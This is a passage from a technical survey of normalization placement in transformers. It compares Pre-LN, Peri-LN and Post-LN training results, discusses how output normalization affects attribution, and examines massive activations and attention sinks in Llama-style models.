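The last factor is proportional to $1/\sigma$. If the stream's standard deviation $\sigma$ grows and the sublayer's own sensitivity does not, the second term shrinks and the sublayer nearly copies its input. In Sun and colleagues' plots for Llama-2-7B, these derivatives approach the identity in deep layers.

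The mathematical argument is weaker than the measurements. Sun and colleagues describe the variance as growing exponentially, but their lemma gives exponential growth only as an upper bound. In the lemma, each layer multiplies the variance by roughly $1 + 1/\sigma$, which adds about the same amount to the standard deviation $\sigma$ each time, so the variance grows quadratically. The lemma also assumes that weights do not grow with depth, which is false in GPT-2 XL.

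The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of each normalization in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. Deeper sublayers then receive smaller inputs and write smaller outputs. In a 130-million-parameter model, this lowered the variance of the last layer from about 175 to 25. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better).

| Parameters | Pre-LN | Pre-LN with LayerNorm Scaling |
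|---|---|---|
| 130M | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1B | 17.02 | 15.71 |

For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the final training loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Part of the gain in the smaller models can be had just by shrinking the initial weights, as many developers already do for deep models. This alone brought the 130M model to 26.04 and the 250M model to 20.98.

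LayerNorm Scaling doesn't make a model harder to analyze, because the factor $1/\sqrt{l}$ is a constant that folds into the gain. An ordinary Pre-LN model could therefore learn the same function, so the improvement must come from how training proceeds.

Studies disagree about whether LayerNorm Scaling makes late layers contribute more. Sun and colleagues found that it increased the angles between layers and the damage from removing late ones. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three other measures of how much a model uses its depth and found no discernible benefit. Interventions on late layers had smaller downstream effects than in the baseline, which suggests that the scaling moved computation earlier. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their depth more.

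LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers in *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival method and tests it on models of up to 512 layers. *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models, adopts LayerNorm Scaling and suggests that it may help more at greater depth, but the evidence so far doesn't support this.

### Normalizing what a sublayer writes

Peri-LN acts on the outputs directly. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both the input and the output of every sublayer. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the output:

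$$x' = x + \text{Norm}(F(x))$$

Kim and colleagues still count OLMo 2 as Peri-LN because it applies QK-norm inside attention, which they consider similar to normalizing the input. The two are only partly similar, because OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the residual stream before computing the value vectors or passing it to the MLPs. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the two designs performed about equally, though full Peri-LN did slightly better at the two smaller model sizes.

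To see how output normalization limits growth, write $u$ for the normalized output. The variance of a sum is

$$\text{Var}(x+u) = \text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(u) + 2\,\text{Cov}(x,u)$$

Normalization fixes the size of $u$. If every gain equals $g$ and the mean is near zero, $\text{Var}(u)$ is about $g^2$, whatever the sublayer computed. If $u$ is also uncorrelated with the stream, the covariance vanishes and

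$$\text{Var}(x_{\text{next}}) \approx \text{Var}(x_{\text{current}}) + g^2$$

The variance therefore grows linearly with depth, and the length grows as the square root of depth. With a starting variance of 1 and gains of 1, a 48-layer model adds 96 sublayer outputs and reaches a variance of 97. The stream's length grows almost tenfold, slightly more than in GPT-2 XL. At ordinary depths, Peri-LN doesn't necessarily produce a shorter stream than Pre-LN. Its advantage is that it limits how large a vector any single sublayer can add.

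If all the outputs point the same way, their lengths add up, so the stream in the example could reach 97 times its original length, and its variance would grow quadratically. In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that in trained Peri-LN models, the average size of the stream's coordinates grows at most linearly with depth, and their variance at most quadratically.

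Kan and colleagues treat training as an optimal control problem. Layers are steps in time, the stream is a moving state, and each sublayer's output is the state's velocity. The loss depends only on the final state. Under Pre-LN, nothing in this formulation penalizes or limits the velocity, so they conclude that an optimal solution can have arbitrarily large outputs. Under Peri-LN, each output must lie on an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the gain, which makes the problem well defined. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also makes the Pre-LN problem well defined, but their upper bound on the stream's size then grows exponentially with depth.

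These theorems describe the growth that Pre-LN permits, which training may not produce. Kan and colleagues found that the stream in their own trained Pre-LN model stayed below the exponential limit. The limit is also looser than necessary. A Pre-LN sublayer receives only normalized vectors, so its output also has a maximum size once its weights are fixed. A Pre-LN stream can grow exponentially with depth only if the weights of successive layers allow larger and larger outputs, as they do in GPT-2 XL. Under Peri-LN, the maximum depends only on the output gain and bias, but these are learned, and the architecture doesn't stop them from growing.

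### The gradient bounds

Kim and colleagues offer a second argument for Peri-LN, based on the gradient for the second weight matrix of the last MLP. Let $h$ be the vector of values just before that matrix, $a$ the MLP's output, $d$ the size of the stream and $\gamma$ the gain. Their results are:

| Placement | Gradient of one weight | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | proportional to $\lvert h_i\rvert$ | grows without limit as $h$ grows |
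| Peri-LN | at most $4\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\lVert h\rVert / \lVert a\rVert$ | growth in $h$ also enlarges $a$, and the two offset each other |
| Post-LN | at most $4\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\lVert h\rVert / \lVert x+a\rVert$ | a long stream $x$ shrinks the gradient |

The Peri-LN bound is the product of four limits from the chain rule. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final vector has length at most 2, and the residual addition passes it on unchanged. The derivative of the normalization contributes at most $2\gamma\sqrt{d}/\lVert a\rVert$, and the weight matrix contributes at most $\lVert h\rVert$. If an extreme input makes $h$ a thousand times larger, $a$ also becomes about a thousand times larger, so the bound barely changes.

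The contrast with Pre-LN and Post-LN is less convincing. The Pre-LN calculation leaves out the final normalization that real Pre-LN models apply before the unembedding. If it is included, the same proof gives Pre-LN the bound in the last row of the table. That bound also fits Pre-LN better, because a Pre-LN stream can become long, whereas Post-LN has already normalized $x$. Post-LN's vanishing gradients come from the repeated divisions along the main path, which a calculation for the last sublayer cannot capture. Training runs provide stronger evidence for Peri-LN.

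### The three placements compared

Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on 30 billion tokens each. They repeated every configuration with five random seeds. They used a learning rate of 0.002 for both Pre-LN and Peri-LN because it worked best for Pre-LN, and searched for Post-LN's learning rate separately. The table shows the average loss on C4, a web text dataset, and the average accuracy on five benchmarks.

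| Parameters | Post-LN loss | Pre-LN loss | Peri-LN loss | Post-LN accuracy | Pre-LN accuracy | Peri-LN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| 1.5B | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 | 45.5 | 53.7 | 56.6 |
| 3.2B | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 46.5 | 56.7 | 58.6 |

A difference of 0.09 in loss corresponds to a difference of about 9 percent in perplexity. The 1.5-billion-parameter Peri-LN model had a slightly lower loss than the Pre-LN model with twice as many parameters.

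Peri-LN was also more reliable. Under Pre-LN, two of the five runs diverged at 400M and three of five at 3.2B. One Post-LN run diverged at 1.5B, and no Peri-LN run diverged at any size. Kim and colleagues excluded the diverged runs from the averages, so the Pre-LN figures at 3.2B average only two runs. Among the remaining runs, Peri-LN scores usually varied much less between seeds. On ARC-Easy at 1.5B, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for Peri-LN and 1.22 for Pre-LN.

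Gradient spikes, sudden jumps in the size of the gradient, probably account for some of this. They were rare under Peri-LN but appeared in Pre-LN runs at every learning rate, especially early in training. Lengthening the warm-up from 10 to 30 percent of training did not make them less frequent in Pre-LN runs. Peri-LN with its output gain fixed at 1 still had fewer spikes and a lower loss than Pre-LN, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the division.

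The difference in average accuracy partly reflects this reliability. Peri-LN's average leads by 1.9, 2.8 and 1.9 points at the three sizes, but its lead shrinks to about 0.6, 1.2 and 1.0 points when only the best seed for each design is compared. Some Pre-LN runs lowered the average by going badly without diverging. Reliability matters to a developer who can afford only one large run, but it is a different benefit from raising the accuracy a model can reach.

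After training, the stream's direction changed less between layers under Pre-LN than under either of the other placements, as measured by angular distance. This is similar to the result of the Curse of Depth experiments. The Peri-LN output gains started near 1 and varied with depth by the end of training. When Kim and colleagues fixed them at 1, the deeper sublayers contributed relatively less to the stream. The recurrence predicts this, since an output of constant size is a smaller fraction of the stream as the stream's norm grows. Learned gains let later sublayers add larger vectors, much as growing weights do under Pre-LN.

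### Was the Post-LN baseline fair?

A loss of 7.46 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,700, which suggests the model failed to train. Kim and colleagues did search for Post-LN's best learning rate at each model size, and found it in a much lower range than for the other designs. But they used only one seed for the search, and Post-LN's range of safe learning rates is narrow. In Chen and Wei's tests, a 64-sublayer Post-LN model diverged at learning rates above 0.0003.

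Other results suggest that a better Post-LN baseline was possible. Sun and colleagues' 130-million-parameter Post-LN model reached a perplexity of 26.95, nearly equal to Pre-LN's 26.73. Their Post-LN models with 250 million parameters or more failed, with perplexities around 1,400, but Sun and colleagues had not tuned the learning rate for Post-LN. Wang, Han and colleagues' Post-LN model trained normally at a learning rate of 0.0006 with 48 layers, twice as many as Kim and colleagues' 400M model.

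The reported loss is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark results. The same 400M Post-LN models answered 62 percent of questions correctly on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, whereas a model that had learned almost nothing should score close to 50 percent. The table is good evidence that Post-LN is difficult to train with standard settings, but it probably exaggerates how much worse a carefully trained Post-LN model would be.

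### How large is the gain over Pre-LN?

Other teams have found a smaller difference between Pre-LN and Peri-LN. In Sun and colleagues' comparison at 130 million parameters, Peri-LN lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 26.51. That difference is within the noise, since perplexity changed by 0.24 when they applied their scaling factor just before the normalization, where dividing by the standard deviation should cancel it. In Meituan's 5-billion-parameter experiment, Peri-LN led by only 0.2 points.

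Kan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on about 9 billion tokens of web text, using settings tuned for Pre-LN. At 774 million parameters, the validation loss was 2.90 for Pre-LN and 2.91 for Peri-LN, and at 1.5 billion it was 2.88 and 2.89. The two differed more in stability. In five short runs of the smallest model, Pre-LN diverged once with weight decay and three times without it, while Peri-LN never did. Multiplying every sublayer's output by 0.1 before adding it to the residual stream gave Peri-LN the lowest loss at each size, at most 0.02 below ordinary Peri-LN. The same scaling lowered the smallest Pre-LN model's loss to 3.13, from 5.43 in a failed run without it.

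These results support using Peri-LN to prevent failed runs more than to get a better model. The protection may not extend to extreme depth, where slow growth of the residual stream is apparently not enough to make models work. In *LayerRoPE*'s experiments, Peri-LN got worse beyond 96 layers, while Pre-LN kept improving up to 256 and Post-LN diverged from 192 layers onward. Tuning each method's learning rate separately did not prevent Peri-LN's decline.

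### What output normalization does to attribution

For an analyst, Peri-LN keeps the most useful property of Pre-LN: the final stream is still a plain sum of what the sublayers wrote. The complication lies inside each term. An attention sublayer adds up the outputs of its heads, $o_1 + \dots + o_H$, and then divides the total by a single number. With RMSNorm, head $k$ contributes

$$\frac{\gamma \odot o_k}{\text{RMS}(o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_H)}$$

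If the analyst records the divisor and freezes it, the contributions again add up exactly to what the sublayer adds to the residual stream. Attribution therefore needs one more frozen scale per sublayer for each token. The direct path from a head to the logits includes one division under Pre-LN and two under Peri-LN, whatever the head's layer. OLMo 2 also has two divisions on this path, but it has only one between a head and a later MLP, because the MLP takes the stream as input without normalizing it.

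Freezing the scale becomes less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a head. Suppose an attention sublayer has two heads, where head A outputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and head B outputs (0, 2, 0, 0). Their sum before normalization is (4, 2, 0, 0), which has a root mean square of about 2.24, so with gains of one the sublayer writes (1.79, 0.89, 0, 0). If the scale is frozen, the predicted output without head A is (0, 0.89, 0, 0). The real model would recompute the scale as 1 and write (0, 2, 0, 0), more than doubling head B's contribution.

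*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the same effect for normalization of the whole stream, where it makes ordinary gradients underestimate a component's importance. The paper corrects for this by holding the divisor constant during backpropagation. With output normalization, the effect occurs within a single sublayer, where fewer terms share the divisor. If eight heads write perpendicular vectors of equal length, removing one enlarges the other seven by about 7 percent. With four heads, as in the smallest Gemma 3 model, removing one enlarges the other three by about 15 percent.

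Peri-LN also makes it hard for a sublayer to leave the residual stream almost unchanged. Under Pre-LN, an attention or MLP sublayer can output a vector near zero when nothing in the text is relevant to its function. Peri-LN's output normalization would scale that vector up to full size, unless it points mainly towards coordinates with small gains. A large contribution to the residual stream is therefore weaker evidence under Peri-LN than under Pre-LN that the sublayer detected something important in the text.

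The output gain is harder to fold into the weights than the input gain. The model computes the divisor before applying the output gain, so multiplying the gain into the preceding weight matrix would change the divisor. An analyst can still combine the gain and the matrix for a single run in which the divisor is frozen. The output gain also multiplies each coordinate separately, which breaks the residual stream's rotation symmetry, so its axes can no longer be rotated without changing the model's output.

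### How tools for Gemma 3 handle it

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides interpretability tools for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Many of the tools are sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active features. The team trained the MLP autoencoders on outputs after the output normalization, so their features are already in the units that the model adds to the residual stream. They trained the attention autoencoders on the heads' outputs before the output matrix and the normalization, so tracing an attention feature to the logits still requires the frozen output scale.

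The release also includes transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP using sparse features. Google's model card for the earlier Gemma 2 versions, *gemma scope 2b pt transcoders*, defines the MLP's output as whatever the model adds to the stream, so the transcoder learns to imitate the output normalization along with the MLP. The analyst then doesn't have to freeze the normalization's scale, but the transcoder only approximates the normalization's effect. It adds its features together, whereas in the real model strengthening one feature shrinks the others because they share a divisor.

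Researchers can use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. The usual method freezes the attention weights and the normalization divisors so that the remaining connections are linear. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, reports that the graphing program circuit-tracer can now work with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, given a simple mapping of the model's parts. Neuronpedia runs Gemma 3 through the same underlying software.

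TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3 module* uses Hugging Face's own normalization code, instead of recomputing the result by hand, when it tests its version of Gemma 3 against the original. This helps keep the forward pass accurate but does not divide an output among heads. To do that, an analyst would multiply each head's result by its part of the output matrix, divide by the sublayer's recorded root mean square, and apply the gain. According to the documentation for Forgather, a project with its own Gemma 3 code, the model stores each gain as its difference from 1. Using the stored number directly would therefore treat a gain of 1 as zero and erase the head's contribution.

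## Massive activations in Llama-style models and what removes them

Peri-LN limits how large a vector one sublayer can add to the residual stream. Pre-LN does not, and trained Pre-LN models do add very large vectors. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP writes enormous values into a few coordinates of the first token, and these values stay in the stream almost to the last layer. The longest vector that Gupta and colleagues measured in this model very likely belongs to such a token.

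Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Under their criterion, which *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) adopts, a model has massive activations if the largest value in its hidden states exceeds 100 in magnitude and is at least 1,000 times the median. They found that these values appear in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token and at delimiters, and stay nearly constant from text to text. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations did not form when Sun and colleagues gave the attention sublayers explicit learnable biases. They concluded that massive activations, or spikes for short, serve as makeshift biases for attention.

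### One spike in Llama 2 7B

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how a model creates and removes a spike. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and therefore 64 sublayers. The first token's vector is of ordinary size until the fourth sublayer, the MLP of the second layer, writes extreme values into a few coordinates. Later sublayers typically add a hundred to a thousand times less to those coordinates, so the spike stays almost unchanged in the residual stream, which is a plain sum. The 62nd sublayer, the MLP of the second-to-last layer, then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels the spike before the unembedding. Other Llama and Qwen models show the same pattern, though some take two sublayers to create the spike and up to four to cancel it.

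The MLP can do this because of its form. Llama's MLPs use a design called SwiGLU, which has three weight matrices. With the normalized input $h$ written as a column,

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU returns nearly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and nearly zero when $z$ is large and negative. For spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it leaves the vector almost unchanged. Both factors in the product are then linear in $h$, so each output coordinate $k$ is a quadratic function $h^{\top}S_k h$, where the matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. In the spike coordinates, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ far exceeds all the others. Only the part of $h$ along the matching unit eigenvector $s$ then matters:

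$$\text{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2(s,h)$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm, with its gain folded into the weights, gives every input the length $\sqrt d$. The paper's printed version omits the square. With $d = 4{,}096$, a vector in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. A vector whose cosine with $s$ is 0.9 produces about 3,300 times $\lambda_k$. The spike coordinates share nearly the same $s$, each with its own $\lambda_k$, so they spike together in fixed proportions.

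Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption about SiLU by comparing its input and output for the first token in six models. They judge that only Llama 2 7B roughly satisfies it, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They instead trace the spike to a single coordinate of the MLP's input, number 310 in Llama 2 7B and number 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-1B, this coordinate averaged about 8.8 for the first token, far more than any other. When they fed the MLP random vectors, the output spiked if the largest value was in coordinate 894 but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1,742.

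The growth is still quadratic after this correction. When one input coordinate $x$ becomes very large, SiLU switches off the hidden units for which $x$ has a negative weight and passes the rest through nearly unchanged. The remaining units still multiply two quantities proportional to $x$, so the output grows as $x^2$.

### Why the first token sets it off

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own normalized vector. Later tokens receive a mixture that also depends on the tokens before them. Training can shape the first token's fixed function to turn its vector towards $s$.

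Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced a spike there. Most of the 113 that did not were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed from their initial values. Tokens rarely produced spikes at later positions.

Full stops and newlines reach the same state as the first token, but through a different mechanism. Their starting vectors point in nearly the same direction as the RMSNorm gain vector, so they have larger norms than other vectors after normalization. In many early attention heads, these tokens then attend mainly to themselves, which approximates the situation of the first token, which can attend only to itself.

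This explains how a model can single out the first token. It doesn't explain why training should want a spike there.

### What RMSNorm does to a spike

Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, one at 1,000 and the rest near 1. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000^2 + 4095\cdot 1^2}{4096}} \approx 15.7$$

RMSNorm with a gain of one turns the spike into about 64 and every other coordinate into about 0.06. No coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ after this normalization, so a spike of 10,000 would also become about 64, and the other coordinates would shrink to about 0.006.

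The normalized vectors of different spike tokens are therefore almost the same. If two tokens both have the spike and their other coordinates are unrelated values of 1 or −1, their cosine similarity is about 0.996. Without the spike, it would be close to zero. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens varied before the fourth sublayer and had almost identical directions after it.

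A head computes its key from the normalized vector with a linear map, so every spike token gets nearly the same key in every text. These keys typically occupy only one or two of the head's 128 dimensions. The head can learn queries that match this fixed key better than they match ordinary keys, which makes the spike token an attention sink. A sink is useful when no token is relevant to the head, because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so attention to them adds little to the residual stream. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) confirmed in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that sink tokens in their own models have short value vectors.

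### Four normalization designs compared

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time to find out which parts of the architecture matter. They define the sink ratio as the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
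|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peri-LN (sandwich) | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with QK-norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The third design places its normalizations where OLMo 2 does. All three alternatives shrank the largest spike at least sevenfold without raising perplexity. Peri-LN's 0.3 lead in perplexity is about 0.03 in loss, which is less than Kim and colleagues found but more than most other teams did. The researchers report only one result per design, so perplexity differences this small may be due to chance, but the differences in spike size are much too large to be.

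With an output gain of one, a Peri-LN sublayer can add at most 64 to any coordinate. Reaching a value of 520 would require nine sublayers adding to the same coordinate, or one sublayer with a learned gain of about eight.

A value of 520 is still large and may act as a spike. If the other coordinates are near 1, it accounts for 98.5 percent of the vector's squared length, and the normalized vector is again nearly constant. If they have grown to about 8, as the variance recurrence for Peri-LN suggests they could by the last layer, it accounts for only about half. The Peri-LN result alone therefore doesn't prove that sinks can form without spikes. Dynamic Tanh is better evidence, because it has no shared divisor to turn a spike into a constant vector, and its sink ratio was the highest of the four. The first token still served as the fixed reference point in that model, which Sun, Canziani and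 colleagues attribute to "alternative strategies" that they don't identify.

They also infer from the QK-norm row that models produce spikes mainly to influence queries and keys. That seems too strong, because this design also removes the normalization before the MLPs and value projections. A value in the thousands would then far outweigh everything else in their inputs, and this alone would discourage spikes.

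Spikes also form without the quadratic MLP. The largest spike was 3,369 in a model with the older two-matrix MLP, which uses the smooth GELU function. It was 688 when a single linear layer replaced each MLP, and 637 when attention sublayers replaced all the MLPs. In the last two models, the extreme values accumulated over many layers instead of appearing at once. SwiGLU makes spikes abrupt and large, but they can build up without it in the additive stream of a Pre-LN model.

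### Sinks as an off switch

If heads use sinks to do nothing, giving them a direct way to do nothing should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention does this by multiplying the attention output by learned gates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared several versions of gated attention in the same 7-billion-parameter setting.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
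| One per coordinate, computed from the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head, computed from the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, computed from the token's current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

The gate has to respond to the text and be able to close each head separately. A gate that met both conditions nearly eliminated sinks and removed most of the spike. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar effect in Pythia-410M, a smaller model with LayerNorm, where gating the attention output lowered the peak coordinate value from 643 to 157 and weakened the sinks.

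Gated attention moved spikes and sinks in the same direction, but other changes moved them in opposite directions. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised the sink ratio to 63.3 percent and halved the largest spike to 1,848. Turning off weight decay lowered the sink ratio to 33.8 percent, while the largest spike grew to 12,275. This is less surprising given how RMSNorm works, because once a spike dominates the vector, making it ten times larger barely changes what the attention heads receive.

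Head size matters more for sinks. Increasing it from 8 to 128 coordinates raised the sink ratio from 4.1 to 46.0 percent, probably because a larger head has more room to separate the sink key from ordinary keys.

Sinks and spikes separated most strikingly when the loss counted only predictions in long contexts, at positions 1,024 to 5,120. The sink ratio fell to 8.0 percent, while the largest spike was 42,365. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words, which matters most when the context is short. Part of the drop in the sink ratio may be a measurement effect, because the ratio covers only the first 64 positions, where these models were never trained to predict anything.

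### Are spikes a rescaling device?

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that models need outliers because outliers and normalization together shrink everything else. In the RMSNorm example, the spike reduced the other coordinates from 1 to 0.06. A model could therefore scale the rest of a token's vector up or down by adjusting a single coordinate. Softmax allows something similar, since attention to a sink leaves less for the other tokens.

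Much of their evidence concerns outlier coordinates, which are large at most tokens, and not massive activations. Qwen3-235B has both. Two of its coordinates exceed 1,000 at the first token, and one of them is also unusually large at most other tokens. Removing the need for attention sinks evidently doesn't remove outlier coordinates. Qwen3-Next, with gated attention, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with learned sinks built into its softmax, still have them but show no massive activations.

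The learned RMSNorm gains are consistent with the rescaling idea. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, the gain at the main outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1. With that gain, the spike in the example would be 0.26 after normalization instead of 64. Such a coordinate strongly affects the divisor but contributes little directly to the next sublayer's input.

They then trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and restricted the outliers in various ways.

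| Model | Largest value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Pre-LN, stream clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Pre-LN, stream clipped at 100 | – | diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, stream clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |

GatedNorm multiplies each coordinate of the normalized vector by a gate between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the same vector. This lets the model rescale directly, and GatedNorm had the lowest loss in the table.

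The clipping runs show that an ordinary Pre-LN model relies on its spikes during training, but not that every transformer needs them. With gated attention, clipping the whole stream at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues matched Pre-LN's perplexity with a largest spike of 92. The word "essential" in the paper's subtitle therefore fits the standard design better than it fits transformers in general.

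The two teams disagree most about Dynamic Tanh. Qiu and colleagues found that it raised loss by 0.25, or about 29 percent higher perplexity, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no increase. Learning rates may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but their plain Dynamic Tanh model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. The 7-billion-parameter models were all trained at 0.0003. Rescaling may matter mainly at high learning rates, but the models also differ in size and data, and nobody has run the comparison that would settle the question.

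Of the two remedies that Qiu and colleagues propose, PreAffine is more convenient for an analyst. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by one number, and GatedNorm adds an input-dependent multiplier for every coordinate. To freeze the scale with GatedNorm in a model as wide as Llama 2 7B, an analyst would have to record 4,096 more numbers per token at each normalization. PreAffine instead multiplies the stream by a learned vector just before RMSNorm, so the large values arise inside the normalization and not in the stream. That vector is fixed after training and folds into the gain, so there is still only one divisor per token. PreAffine lowered the largest value from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954.

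### Do spikes regulate gradients?

Chen and colleagues begin with a puzzle. Under Pre-LN, sublayers read a normalized copy of the stream, so the exact size of a spike hardly matters to the forward pass. It does matter during backpropagation, when attention weights carry gradients in the opposite direction. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, then the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

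$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

In a text of 2,048 tokens, each token receives a total attention weight of 1 on average. A first token that gets half of every token's attention receives about 1,024. The gradients passed back through these weights partly cancel, so the first token's gradient exceeds the average by a smaller factor. In models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token's input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink.

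A spike counteracts the excess because RMSNorm divides gradients by the root mean square of its input. The spike of 1,000 in the example makes gradients about 16 times smaller, and a spike of 3,818 would make them about 60 times smaller. On this account, training enlarges the spike because disruptive gradients would otherwise flow from the first token back into the stream.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea with a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2 + C)$, where $C$ is learned. This leaves long value vectors almost unchanged but shrinks the short ones typical of sink tokens, along with the gradients that flow back through them. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the gradient excess at the first token fell from about 40 times to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the norm of the first token's residual stream became much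 smaller.

V-scale also changes the forward pass, so they trained a control model that applies the altered gradient but leaves the value vectors unchanged. Spikes shrank in that model too, and substantial sinks remained. This is the best evidence for any of the competing explanations of why spikes grow, because the intervention changes only the gradients. A gate on the value vectors seems to have a similar effect. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an ablation in which such a gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while attention to the first token was still 0.297.

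Most of the 7-billion-parameter results are compatible with the gradient account. Gated attention removes sinks and most of the spike, as the account predicts. Under Dynamic Tanh, a spike could not reduce the gradients of other coordinates, so training would not favor one, however many sinks there were. The long-context models are harder to explain, because the account predicts small spikes for models with few sinks, but these models had few measured sinks and the largest spikes of all. Unless the 64-token measurement missed sinks that appear later in the text, something else must also make spikes grow. Chen and colleagues allow that the data, numerical precision and optimizer may also contribute.

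### Do spikes cause sinks?

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations, which it traces to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The RMSNorm before that layer's MLP lengthens the first token's vector much more than the other tokens' vectors, because the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large gains. The MLP then amplifies it. This agrees with the Llama 2 7B account and adds a role for RMSNorm's gain.

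Their claim about sinks is harder to accept as a general rule, since the Dynamic Tanh model had more sinks than Pre-LN and hardly any spike. Even in Qwen3-4B, a sink appears in layer 7's attention, before the MLP that creates the spike runs. Shi and colleagues say this is because the first token's direction had already become fixed. If so, the sink depends on a constant direction, and a spike is one way to produce it.

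Interventions on trained models show that attention sinks depend on massive activations in some models but not in others. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three largest spike coordinates at zero or at a typical value throughout the stream. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama 3 8B, but it hardly changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550) and rose in Pythia-410M (0.640 to 0.713). The loss more than doubled in all three models, whereas holding three random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. All three models therefore depend on their spike coordinates, but only Llama 3 8B depends on them for its sinks.

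Li used only eight text sequences, and holding coordinates fixed at every layer is a drastic intervention. Mao and colleagues made a narrower intervention in Llama-3.2-1B, changing only the first token's trigger coordinate at the input of the spike-producing MLP. When they lowered it far enough below zero, the spike disappeared and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46, which left about half of the sink in place.

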